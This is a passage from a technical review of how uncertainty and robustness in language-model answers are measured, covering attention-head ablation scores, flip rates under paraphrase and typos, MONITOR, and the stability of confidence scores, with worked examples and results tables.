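Some of this disagreement may only be about wording, as when one subnetwork favours "sleep" and another favours "sleeping". Kim and colleagues therefore compute an agreement score A between 0 and 1, which is high when the subnetworks favour tokens with similar output embeddings. They multiply the mutual information by 1 − A, so an agreement of 0.8 reduces a mutual information of 0.39 to 0.08. The answer's score is the average of these reduced values over its tokens.

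ASMI can easily miss a prediction that depends on a particular combination of heads, because it doesn't look for the smallest disturbance that changes an answer. A token that depends on a single head changes in about 15% of the subnetworks, but a token that changes only when two particular heads are both off does so in about 2%.

### How much ASMI adds

Kim and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions whose answers are in a text supplied with the question. CoQA uses stories, SQuAD uses encyclopedia passages, and BabiQA uses short artificial texts about where people have gone. The best version of ASMI was significantly better than the strongest of 17 other scores in three of the 12 comparisons, significantly worse in four and tied in five. One version also uses ten sampled answers. The version described above needs only the greedy answer, and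 it matched or beat semantic entropy in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

ASMI's scores are strongly correlated with entropy, so good results could simply mean that it is an expensive way to measure the same thing. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula using token entropy and the answer's probability, removed the part of ASMI that these two scores explain, and checked whether the remainder still detected errors in answers they had not used for fitting. These are its AUROCs in percent:

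| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| CoQA | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| SQuAD | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| TriviaQA, no text supplied | 49.5 | 51.1 |

Five of the six results with supplied text were better than chance, but the effects were small. The SQuAD result for Qwen3-4B is also fragile, because a second random choice of heads gave 50.1%. Adding ASMI to the other two scores never raised their combined AUROC by more than two points.

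The extra information is concentrated in answers the model gives with high probability. On BabiQA, Qwen3-4B got 31% of its confident but fragile answers wrong, compared with 10% of its confident and stable ones. In some confident errors, most subnetworks repeated the wrong location (for example, "bedroom"), while a few gave the correct one ("garden").

This could help someone who already filters answers by confidence. Kim and colleagues kept the more probable half of Qwen3-4B's answers, then discarded half of those using either ASMI or entropy. The table shows the share of the remaining answers that were wrong.

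| Dataset | Confident half | After filtering by ASMI | After filtering by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA, no text supplied | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

ASMI roughly halved the error rate on BabiQA and CoQA, where it was a better filter than entropy. Its lead over entropy is stronger evidence in its favour than the halving, because the error rate fell by more than half on TriviaQA even though entropy was the better filter there. The gain didn't appear on SQuAD, and ASMI didn't improve a selection rule fitted to all the answers instead of only the confident ones.

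### Facts recalled from the weights

Kim and colleagues predicted that ASMI would work less well when the model must recall the answer from its weights. Attention heads carry information from the supplied text, but earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers. On TriviaQA without supporting text, ASMI did significantly worse than the best other score for three of the four models.

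They also asked the SQuAD questions without the passages. ASMI's score for ranking errors was 0.034 lower than that of the answer's probability with the passages and 0.054 lower without them. Only the second difference was statistically significant. This fits the prediction but doesn't strongly support it, because the two differences are similar and their margins of error overlap.

In a more revealing experiment, Kim and colleagues switched off the heads each token depended on most. They took the 200 tokens with the highest mutual information in each dataset and removed eight heads for each token. This changed 43% of the tokens on CoQA and 63% on TriviaQA, while tokens with low mutual information almost never changed. Recalled answers were therefore at least as fragile as answers read from a text. But measuring their fragility added little to what probability and entropy had already shown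 about whether they were wrong. A model may store a fact firmly and still depend on a few heads to retrieve it.

The opposite problem occurred with Llama-2-7B on BabiQA. Switching off heads barely changed the model's predictions, whether they were right or wrong. The average mutual information was 0.002 in both cases, so ASMI provided little basis for telling them apart.

### When uncertainty means disagreement under disturbance

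ASMI could be called a measure of either robustness or uncertainty, depending on what the disturbed copies of the model represent. In Bayesian statistics, epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among the models that remain plausible after seeing the data. Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that randomly switching off parts of a network approximates sampling from those plausible models, provided the network was also trained with parts randomly switched off. On this view, an answer that changes when parts are switched off is uncertain by definition.

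Most modern language models are trained without this random switching, so it is unclear what a subnetwork with five missing heads represents. Kim and colleagues treat their mutual information as a measure of disagreement and don't claim that it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. That caution seems right, because raising the chance of switching off each head from 15% to 30% would probably increase the disagreement without changing the model's knowledge. ASMI's values can therefore be used to rank answers, but not to measure how much uncertainty there is.

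One of the uncertainty scores that Detavernier and De Bock tested uses the same formula with a different disturbance. They trained ten copies of a classifier on random resamples of its training data, then subtracted the average entropy of the copies' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. The copies differ as classifiers trained on other samples of patients might, so there is better reason to call their disagreement epistemic uncertainty, even though the calculation also tests how stable the prediction is.

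A robustness measure can also amount to an uncertainty score. Suppose we apply the formula ε = Δ / (1 + Δ) to a language model's next-token probabilities for one fixed prompt. The toy model's top two probabilities are 0.705 and 0.260, so the gap Δ is 0.445 and ε is 0.31. This ε measures robustness because it is the smallest contamination of the distribution that can remove Canberra's lead. But it depends only on Δ, which is a standard uncertainty score. Detavernier and De Bock instead use the formula in their classifiers, where ε differs from that score because it also reflects how rare the features are.

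Komanduri and colleagues define "mechanistic uncertainty" as the fragility of the computation behind an answer, so uncertainty and robustness overlap by definition. Under this definition, a misconception counts as certain if no disturbance changes it. This use of the word is coherent, but it makes it easy to mistake a large margin for evidence of knowledge. Calling the quantity robustness would avoid this problem.

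### What the modest AUROCs imply

Llama's AUROC of 74% on TriviaQA means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one was harder to change in about a quarter of pairs. For Gemma on MedQA, the figure was about 44%. It therefore makes sense to check answers that are easy to change, but not to trust the rest without checking.

Even a perfect measure of robustness would have a low AUROC on a model that makes many firm mistakes or gives many correct answers by a narrow margin, so these values don't show that the methods measure robustness badly. An AUROC of 56% could mean that the margin is a noisy measure or that Gemma's errors on medical questions are almost as stable as its correct answers, and the experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

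A fairer test of a robustness measure would use one disturbance to predict the effects of another. Researchers could record the causal robustness margin and ASMI for thousands of answers, then reword the questions and see which answers change. Komanduri and colleagues and Kim and colleagues mostly compared their measures with correctness and with existing uncertainty scores. Liu and colleagues came closer to this test by choosing prompts by TCB and then altering the inputs, but they compared whole prompts instead of individual answers. It is therefore still unclear whether an answer that stays the same when the network's internal computation is disturbed also stays the same when its prompt changes.

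## Rewording the question

Most users can't disturb a model's internal computation, but they can reword a question. If the meaning stays the same, the answer should too. Researchers test this by paraphrasing questions, adding typing errors or changing the order of multiple-choice options. In the best-controlled of these tests, small edits rarely changed an answer that had a clear lead over the alternatives. But a wrong answer can stay the same under rewording just as a right one can.

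### Measuring the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of answers that change when the prompt changes. Measuring it requires a rule for what counts as the same answer. Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning, because a model may word the same answer in several ways. When multiple-choice options are reordered, answers have to be compared by content rather than by letter, because a model that answers "B" both times has changed its answer if B now labels a different option.

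Sampling also changes answers, even when the prompt stays the same. If the toy model answers the same prompt twice, the two answers differ with probability

1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_V²)

which is 0.43 for its probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Suppose a reworded question changes these to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. If q_i is the new probability of token i, an answer to the old wording and an answer to the new one differ with probability

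1 − (p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + … + p_V q_V) = 0.53

Most of the 53% flip rate comes from random sampling, so it overstates how fragile the answer is to rewording. Two answers sampled with the same wording would differ 43% of the time for the old wording and 54.5% for the new one, or 49% on average. Rewording therefore adds only about 4 points. This excess always equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities. Under greedy decoding the flip rate is zero, because Canberra ranks first with both wordings.

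A majority vote reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. If a model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each run takes the majority of ten samples, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 39% of the time. An experiment that uses sampling therefore also needs to rerun the unchanged prompts.

### Typing errors in French

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, avoided the problem by not sampling. They computed the probability of each multiple-choice option directly and took the most probable one as the answer. They started with 4,200 French questions covering seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and judging product reviews. In each question they removed apostrophes, removed accents or replaced letters with neighbouring ones on a French keyboard.

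Every question has two altered versions. The light version changes about 5% of the words (2.5% for apostrophes), and the heavy version keeps those edits and adds roughly as many again. The edits don't change numbers or words such as "où" ("where"), which would become "ou" ("or") without its accent. Two language models screened every question for changes in meaning, and three people checked a random 5% of the questions and those that failed the screening. Yu and colleagues replaced four questions as a result.

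They tested six models on 3,360 of the questions. The table gives percentages of all answers, and the last three columns are for heavy edits.

| Model | Flips, light edits | Flips, heavy edits | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
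| Gemma-3-4B | 7.7 | 11.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.1 | −0.6 |

Most flips don't show up in accuracy. Gemma-3-4B changed 11.5% of its answers under heavy edits, but its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points because many wrong answers became right. Within each family, larger models flipped less often. Of the three kinds of heavy edit, keyboard errors lowered accuracy the most, by 0.9 to 4.0 points.

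Yu and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers to the original questions by the gap between the probabilities of the top two options, then divided them into four equal groups. If the gap were unrelated to fragility, each group would contain about 25% of the flips from right to wrong. The group with the smallest gaps contained 73% to 97% of them under light edits and 63% to 94% under heavy edits, depending on the model. Gemma-3-4B had the lowest share in both cases, and the other five models were always above 83%.

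A large gap was good evidence that an answer would stay correct when the question was reworded, but most answers with a small gap stayed correct too. For Qwen3-8B under heavy edits, the published shares imply that about 16% of the answers in the smallest-gap group became wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest.

Correcting the spelling also flipped answers in both directions. Yu and colleagues ran the altered questions through a spelling and grammar checker before giving them to the models. For Qwen3-8B under heavy edits, this corrected 83 wrong answers but made 52 right answers wrong. For Gemma-3-4B, the numbers were 146 and 125. Faulty corrections may explain some of the damage. But removing typing errors would rarely do harm if they mattered only because they hid information. Many of these predictions were probably near-ties that almost any change to the text could flip.

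Yu and colleagues also compared keeping the misspelled words with deleting them. On average, every model gave the correct option a larger lead when the misspelled words were present, so the models could still use them. But on the questions that flipped from right to wrong, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B did better with the words deleted. The misspellings may have misled these two models, though some of this difference would appear simply because the questions were selected for failing when misspelled.

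### Adding an option to a medical question

The study of medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, made a larger change, to the answer options themselves. It gave 12 models 1,680 multiple-choice questions, sampled ten answers for each of up to four orders of the options, and took a majority vote. It then added "None of the options is correct" as an extra wrong option or, in a harsher version, replaced the correct answer with it, making it the right choice.

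Both changes do more than reword the question. The milder one adds a new alternative. The harsher one changes which answer is right, so a model can't succeed by repeating its original answer. Under the harsher change, a "flip" means that the model answered the original question correctly and then chose a wrong option instead of indicating that the right one was missing.

With the milder change, some of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's initially correct answers flipped. Those answers had started with more than four times the average uncertainty, measured by disagreement between samples. In ten other models, the flipped answers had started with about two to three times the average.

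The figure for Qwen2.5-VL-72B may not be reliable. In a separate test of how well uncertainty predicts flips, about 25% of the model's correct answers flipped. A quarter of a group can't average more than four times the whole group's average uncertainty, even if the rest has none. The two analyses presumably counted flips differently.

With the harsher change, flipped answers had started only 2% to 54% above the average. The gap is small partly for arithmetic reasons. For example, about 97% of Molmo-7B's correct answers flipped, so their average had to be close to the average for all its correct answers.

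AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how many answers flip. The best score overall was the probability of the letter the model chose. Its AUROC for predicting which correct answers would flip was 67% to 87% with the milder change and 58% to 77% with the harsher one. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers to the original questions was 49% to 72%. In all 12 models, this probability predicted flips under the milder change better than it detected errors.

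That is good evidence that token probability has more to do with fragility than with correctness, at least on hard questions like these, of which the most accurate model got only 47% right. Wrong answers that became right also tended to start with above-average uncertainty. High uncertainty therefore predicted that an answer would change, but not whether the change would improve it.

Sampling may explain part of the result. When a model's samples are split almost evenly, the majority answer can easily change on a second run of the same question. Such answers also count as uncertain when uncertainty is measured by disagreement. Rerunning the original questions would show how many of the flips the new option caused.

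### Wrong under every wording

Both studies mainly test whether correct answers become wrong. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim and colleagues instead start with wrong answers to factual questions and look for any version of the question that produces the right one. They write 30 paraphrases of each question and combine them with several instructions and five decoding settings.

This gives three kinds of error. A "semantic illusion" is a wrong answer that at least one version corrects. If no version does, the error is a confabulation when the model never expresses doubt, and "expressed uncertainty" when it does so at least once. These are the shares of each kind when Kim and colleagues used ten paraphrases:

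| Kind of error | Instructions ask only for an answer | One instruction also invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Almost two thirds of the errors therefore depended on the form of the prompt or the decoding settings. The paraphrases don't seem to have revealed the answers, because on average they barely changed the probability of the correct answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had access to the relevant knowledge but applied it inconsistently.

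That conclusion is too strong for some of these errors. On questions with a semantic illusion, the median share of the 30 paraphrases answered correctly was 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. One correct answer is enough for the label, so a model can get it by guessing. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of 30 independent attempts has a 79% chance of at least one success. Paraphrases of one question aren't fully independent, so the real chance would be lower. Still, a label that required several correct answers would be better evidence of knowledge.

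Trying more paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on the errors that no rewording can correct. They found that the labels settled after about ten paraphrases. Across decoding settings, the labels agreed 85% of the time, even though Llama's responses matched word for word only 34% of the time.

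Confabulations are the closest this study comes to confident, stable errors, but the definition doesn't require the model to repeat the same error. A model that gives Australia's capital as Sydney under one wording and Melbourne under another is still confabulating if it never answers Canberra or expresses doubt. Its high flip rate would reveal the problem. If the model answers Sydney every time, neither sampling nor rewording can detect the error.

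Errors that rewording could correct were no easier to detect from the original prompt than other errors. When the model was asked only for an answer, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 36% of semantic illusions and 34% of confabulations. The detectors used only the original question, and an answer to that wording can look certain even if another wording would change it.

### Turning rewording into an uncertainty score

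An uncertainty score can detect this kind of fragility by using several prompts instead of one. SPUQ treats disagreement between the answers to different versions of a question as uncertainty. This can reveal errors that repeated sampling of one prompt misses, but it doesn't separate disagreement caused by the wording from variation that already exists within each wording.

The formula that ASMI uses for subnetworks can separate them if we replace the subnetworks with wordings:

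entropy of all the answers = average entropy within a wording + disagreement between wordings

In the three invented cases below, a model answers each of five versions of the question about Australia's capital many times. Entropy is in nats.

| Behaviour | Entropy, original wording | Entropy, all answers | Disagreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording gives Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
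| Three wordings, including the original, always give Canberra, and two always give Sydney | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every wording always gives Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the model is uncertain under every wording, while in the second it is certain each time but its answer depends on the wording. Sampling answers only to the original wording would miss the second problem, and pooling answers across wordings would detect both problems without distinguishing them. The distinction matters because a better prompt could fix the second problem but not the first. The experimenter needs several answers to each wording to tell these two cases apart, because they can produce the same data when there is only one answer per wording.

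The second case resembles Qwen2.5-14B, whose answers Chetvergov and colleagues found stable under sampling but sensitive to the instruction. The third case is the firm misconception again, which scores zero on every measure in the table.

### Measuring the shift in probability

A model may give the same answer to every wording but with very different probabilities, which a flip rate can't detect. MONITOR, introduced by Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, measures such changes. It first puts the correct answer in front of the question and records the probability P_0 that the model then gives to that answer. It compares this with the probabilities P_1 to P_R for R wordings without the hint:

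PFD = (|P_0 − P_1| + |P_0 − P_2| + … + |P_0 − P_R|) / R

PFD stands for "prompt-framing degree". A second quantity, IRD, is calculated in the same way from prompts that begin with a misleading word. For a single fact, the full score is

MONITOR = √(0.33 × (PFD² + IRD² + PFD × IRD)) / P_0

and a lower score means more reliable knowledge. Wang and colleagues give the probabilities of "French" when they asked two models for the official language of Haiti:

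| Model | "French." before the question | Different wording | "Irish." before the question | PFD | IRD | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.761 | 0.527 | 0.411 | 0.234 | 0.350 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.928 | 0.849 | 0.622 | 0.079 | 0.306 | 0.22 |

The last three columns are calculated from the models' probabilities. Both models answered "French" every time, so the flip rate is zero, but the probability of that answer varied much more in BLOOMZ-3B. Haiti's other official language is Haitian Creole, so a probability below 1 may also reflect a second correct answer.

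PFD doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because it compares each prompt with one that contains the answer. Suppose P_0 is 0.95 in the three invented cases. PFD is then 0.35 in the first, where wording has no effect, and 0.41 in the second, where the result depends entirely on wording. In the third case PFD is 0.95, so MONITOR can expose a firm misconception, but only because the experimenter supplies the correct answer. Comparing the reworded prompts with one another would be a better way to measure sensitivity to wording alone.

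Wang and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 16,000 facts, using seven wordings of each question. MONITOR correlated with average accuracy at −0.85. Since both depend on the probability of the correct answer, the correlation is weak evidence that MONITOR measures anything that accuracy doesn't.

A better test compares models with similar accuracy. On questions about the languages people speak, Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B were 93% and 92% accurate with the basic prompt. Vicuna-13B had the lower MONITOR score (0.19 against 0.43), and its accuracy varied less between prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points against 9.0. But Vicuna-7B also had a MONITOR score of 0.43, and its standard deviation was 27.6 points. Its accuracy with the basic prompt was lower, at 82%. MONITOR is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will vary between prompts unless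 the models are otherwise similar.

MONITOR takes less computation than a full accuracy study because it tests the wordings and the misleading words separately rather than in every combination. For the largest model on the language questions, this reduced the computation from 42.7 GPU-hours to 14.4.

The form of a prompt can matter more than its wording. Vicuna-7B named the correct country for 73% of places when Wang and colleagues asked a question, but only 35% when they gave it a sentence to complete. Newer models may well be more consistent, but the gap is a reason to test several forms before deciding that a model lacks a fact.

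### Ranking inputs by their neighbours

All these methods require someone to write or generate altered prompts. *SALMAN* (2025) ranks inputs by local stability without designing a disturbance for each one. It compares distances between a model's representations of different inputs with distances between the corresponding outputs. For two inputs a and b, the basic quantity is

distortion = distance between outputs / distance between inputs

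Suppose two questions are 0.2 apart and the model's outputs for them are 1.0 apart. Their distortion is the ratio of the two distances, 5, so the model has magnified a small difference. If the outputs were 0.1 apart, the distortion would be 0.5. An input whose close neighbours have high distortion ranks as fragile. The method works on a whole collection of inputs at once, without reworded copies or changes to the model's weights.

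The paper tests the ranking by using it to choose targets for adversarial attacks, which deliberately alter an input to make the model fail. It reports that the ranking made attacks more efficient and that using it to guide training made models more robust. Both results suggest that the ranking is informative about fragility. But high distortion isn't always a fault. A good model should give completely different answers to "What is the capital of Austria?" and "What is the capital of Australia?", even though the questions are almost identical as text. If an input is ranked as fragile, that is a reason to test the answer with real paraphrases, but it doesn't prove that a paraphrase would change the answer.

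## Whether the confidence scores themselves are stable

A model's answer can stay the same under a disturbance while its confidence score changes drastically. *Calibration Is Not Enough* asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters which element has the symbol Ti, using ten slightly different instructions. The answers all meant the same thing, but the model stated a confidence of 1.00 five times and 0.00 five times. A program that refers low-confidence answers to a person would have referred half of these.

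The score can also stay the same while the answer changes. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was asked to name the type of lens that is thicker at the edges than in the middle. Some of its sampled answers were "concave", which is correct, and others were "convex". P(IK), the probe at the end of the question, gave both a score of 0.90 because it uses the hidden state from before the model answers.

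### Three measures of how a score behaves

*Calibration Is Not Enough* proposes three measures for scores between 0 and 1, none of which requires knowing the right answer.

Robustness concerns changes to the prompt. The experimenters put each question into ten prompts with different instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and use greedy decoding. They keep the prompts whose answers mean the same as the answer to the default prompt, then take the standard deviation (SD) of the scores:

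Robustness = 1 − average over questions of SD(scores across the remaining prompts)

Stability concerns different wordings of the answer. The experimenters sample ten answers to a single prompt, group them by meaning and look at the largest group, L:

Stability = 1 − average over questions of SD(scores within L)

Sensitivity compares L with the smallest group, S. If D(L, S) is the average absolute difference between a score in L and a score in S, and D(L, L) is the same average within L, then

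Sensitivity = average over questions of |D(L, S) − D(L, L)|

Suppose six of ten answers about Australia's capital mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Three Canberra answers score 0.8, the other three score 0.6, and the Melbourne answer scores 0.3. The standard deviation within the Canberra group is 0.1, so stability on this question is 0.9. D(L, S) is 0.4 and D(L, L) is 0.1 (counting each answer's comparison with itself), so sensitivity is 0.3.

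A confidence score that is always 0.7 doesn't help find errors, but its robustness and stability are both 1, the best possible value. Only its sensitivity is poor, at 0.

High sensitivity doesn't prove that a score is useful either. The paper's simulation also included a score that is randomly 0 or 1, with a better chance of 1 on easier questions. This score doesn't depend on the answer, yet its sensitivity was 0.18. The formula uses absolute differences, so random variation counts towards sensitivity, as does giving wrong answers more confidence than right ones.

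### Ten scores on eleven models

These are the results on TriviaQA, averaged over the models:

| Score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 70% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Sequence likelihood after Platt scaling | 70% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Boosted probability (a variant of likelihood) | 71% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| P(True) | 70% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
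| Verbalised confidence | 60% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Attention score (untrained, from attention heads) | 56% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Hidden score (untrained, from hidden states) | 52% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Probe at the end of the answer (SAPLMA) | 67% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Probe at the end of the question (P(IK)) | 64% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Separate trained classifier | 60% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

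The robustness values make the confidence scores look more stable than they are. Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so robustness can't fall below 0.5, and a value of 0.86 indicates considerable variation.

That value belongs to the answer probe, which was good at finding errors but the least robust of the ten scores on all four datasets. It uses the hidden state at the answer's last token, so the last word can greatly affect the score. On the lens question, it gave "Concave lens" a score of 0.07 and "Concave" 1.00. The hidden score, by contrast, is almost perfectly robust and stable, but its AUROC is barely above chance, so in practice it isn't much better than a constant.

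All three measures depend on how widely a score's values are spread, which makes it hard to compare scores. Platt scaling, for example, adjusts the sequence likelihoods with a formula that preserves their order, and the average AUROC was the same before and after on all four datasets. But it also narrows their range. In the Ti example, likelihoods between 0.79 and 1.00 became scores between 0.68 and 0.73. On TriviaQA, robustness rose from 0.95 to 0.99 and sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0.05, although the ranking of the answers was unchanged. A fairer measure would compare a score's variation between prompts with its variation between questions.

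Sensitivity is somewhat related to correctness. The average sensitivity of P(True) was 0.35 when one of the two groups of answers was right and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both were right or both wrong. Much of the change in P(True) was therefore unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

The robustness test was also fairly gentle. It left out prompts that changed the answer (36% of the prompts on PopQA and 12% on TriviaQA), and it never reworded the question itself. For verbalised confidence, the experimenters also varied how they asked for it, for example as a percentage or as a phrase such as "highly likely". Robustness then fell from 0.99 to 0.91, which means the average standard deviation was about six times as large.

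### Paraphrasing the fact itself

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) had already tested confidence scores on reworded facts in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*. They compared five kinds of score on eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. One task was to separate true statements, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", from false ones, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". Trained probes did best. Sequence probability was the least reliable overall, though it beat the prompting methods on models without instruction tuning.

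They then had a language model write ten paraphrases of each statement and kept those with the same meaning, about eight on average. Each score separated true statements from false ones almost equally well across different sets of paraphrases. Even for the score whose performance varied most, the standard deviation was only 3 percentage points.

Confidence scores for individual facts were much less stable. For many facts, the probe gave every paraphrase nearly the same score, but for others the standard deviation was as high as 0.5, which means about half the paraphrases scored near 0 and the other half near 1. Paraphrasing can therefore change the scores for particular facts without changing the average performance of the scoring method, just as it can flip individual answers without changing average accuracy.

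Mahaut and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode some facts unstably. The variation could also come from the probe. They trained it only on the original wordings, so its scores may be inaccurate for unfamiliar sentences about facts that the model encodes well. The probe kept much of its accuracy on French and Polish translations, which suggests that it works on unfamiliar text on average, but it may still have been inaccurate on the facts whose scores varied most.

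*Calibration Is Not Enough* later confirmed some of the earlier findings. A trained probe again detected errors best on three of the four datasets, although likelihood scores and P(True) did better on TriviaQA. The results differed more on stability, where the best probe was the score most easily disturbed. Mahaut and colleagues had expected verbalised confidence to catch up with probes as models improved, but in the later study it was still well behind the answer probe on all four datasets.

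Token probabilities can be just as unstable. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models assigned to multiple-choice options across paraphrases of the same sentence. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except one Qwen model, where it was above 0.7.

This kind of instability causes practical problems, for example in conformal prediction, which uses a score to choose a set of possible answers that should include the right one a fixed share of the time. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) used a target of 90%. With one standard score, fully rewording the questions raised the share from 90.4% to 99.0% on the CosmosQA benchmark, presumably because the sets had become larger than necessary. On HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose plausible endings, the share stayed at about 90%.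 With a score designed to account for paraphrases, the share stayed within about one point of the target on all three benchmarks tested.

### When methods disagree about what a model knows

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tests six methods for classifying whether a model knows the answer to a question. Three use token probability, verbalised confidence and a probe, respectively. The other three ask the model whether its answer is true, ask whether it needs more information, or add the option "none of the above" and check whether the model chooses it. A method "accepts" a question if it classifies the model as knowing the answer, and otherwise "rejects" it.

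To compare two runs of one method, Zhao and colleagues calculate how far the accepted questions overlap, and do the same for the rejected ones:

Overlap = questions in both runs' lists / questions in either run's list

The main measure of agreement is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, which is low if either overlap is low. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, shuffling the answer options reduced this mean to 40% for the token-probability method.

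Based on the published rejection rates, the method rejected 232 of the 1,000 test questions with the original order and about 212 after shuffling, but only about 97 both times. Those 97 are 28% of the questions rejected at least once. The same overlap for accepted questions was 72%, and the two figures together give the 40% on the main measure. The verdict was the same for 75% of all questions. If the two runs had rejected questions independently at these rates, the verdicts would have matched 65% of the time and the main measure would have been 21%. The method did better than chance, but most of the questions it rejected in one run were accepted in the other.

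Some of those changes may have been justified, since a new answer may call for a new verdict. Among the questions that the method accepted both times, the model gave the same answer only 66% of the time. Adding extra spaces to the prompt left 99% of these answers unchanged, and agreement was 74%. When the answer stays the same, the score is therefore less erratic than the 40% suggests.

The usual performance measures don't show these changes. The method of prompting Mistral-7B to classify its own answer as true or false had an F1 score of 0.50 for identifying gaps in knowledge, both on the original prompts and on average over the altered ones. But with shuffled options, the agreement measure was only 46%, compared with about 33% by chance.

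The lowest agreement between different methods was 7%. This figure uses a simpler measure, the share of questions on which two methods give the same verdict. One case was Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, where the probe rejected 98.7% of questions and the method that asks about further information rejected 6.4%. If r_1 and r_2 are the rejection rates, chance agreement is

r_1 × r_2 + (1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) = 0.987 × 0.064 + 0.013 × 0.936 = 7.5%

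So the reported 7% is about what chance would produce. But with these rejection rates, agreement had to fall between 5.1% and 7.7%, and would have been only 7.7% even if both methods had ranked every question in the same order. The 7% therefore shows that the methods used very different cutoffs between knowing and not knowing, but it is almost no evidence about whether their underlying scores agree.

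High agreement between two methods can be just as uninformative. Adding a "none of the above" option and asking about further information led to the same decision on up to 89% of questions. But both methods accept most questions, so their decisions would often match by chance. At their rejection rates for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, chance alone would produce 88% agreement.

Badly chosen thresholds also caused some of the disagreement within methods. Zhao and colleagues set thresholds using a separate set of questions, and some were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. When the options were shuffled, replacing these extreme values with 0.5 raised the agreement measure for verbalised confidence on HellaSwag from 5% to 48%.

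Correlations between the scores avoid the problem because they need no threshold. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a study of language models that mark students' work, found that the average correlations between uncertainty scores were generally above 0.5 and were especially high between scores that used similar evidence. Some of this similarity may come from shared errors, since scores calculated from the same sampled answers share the same sampling noise.

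### Measurement noise or a real difference

A noisy score will correlate weakly with everything, including properties closely related to what it is meant to measure. A low correlation between a knowledge metric and local robustness could therefore mean that the two properties differ, or that at least one of the measurements is poor. Charles Spearman published the standard formula for this effect in 1904:

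observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same items. Suppose knowledge and robustness have a true correlation of 0.7, and the knowledge score has a reliability of 0.4 and the robustness measure 0.8. The observed correlation would be 0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.40. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the two properties are only weakly related.

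Repeated measurement can distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could write 40 paraphrases of each question, calculate the knowledge score on half of them and the robustness measure on the other half, and average the results for each question. Using separate paraphrases prevents an odd wording from affecting both measures and creating a false correlation. If errors are independent between paraphrases, averaging reduces them, and the observed correlation rises towards its true value. If the scores were already reliable and the properties really differ, the correlation stays the same.

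| Paraphrases averaged for each measure | True correlation 0.7, noisy scores | True correlation 0.4, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Checking whether the same questions change their verdicts in every run would test the confidence score's stability better than comparing the totals. Zhao and colleagues found that their agreement figures hardly changed when they used different random seeds to alter the prompts, and they conclude that randomness didn't cause the inconsistency. But a very noisy score would also produce nearly the same total each time, because random errors average out over 1,000 questions.

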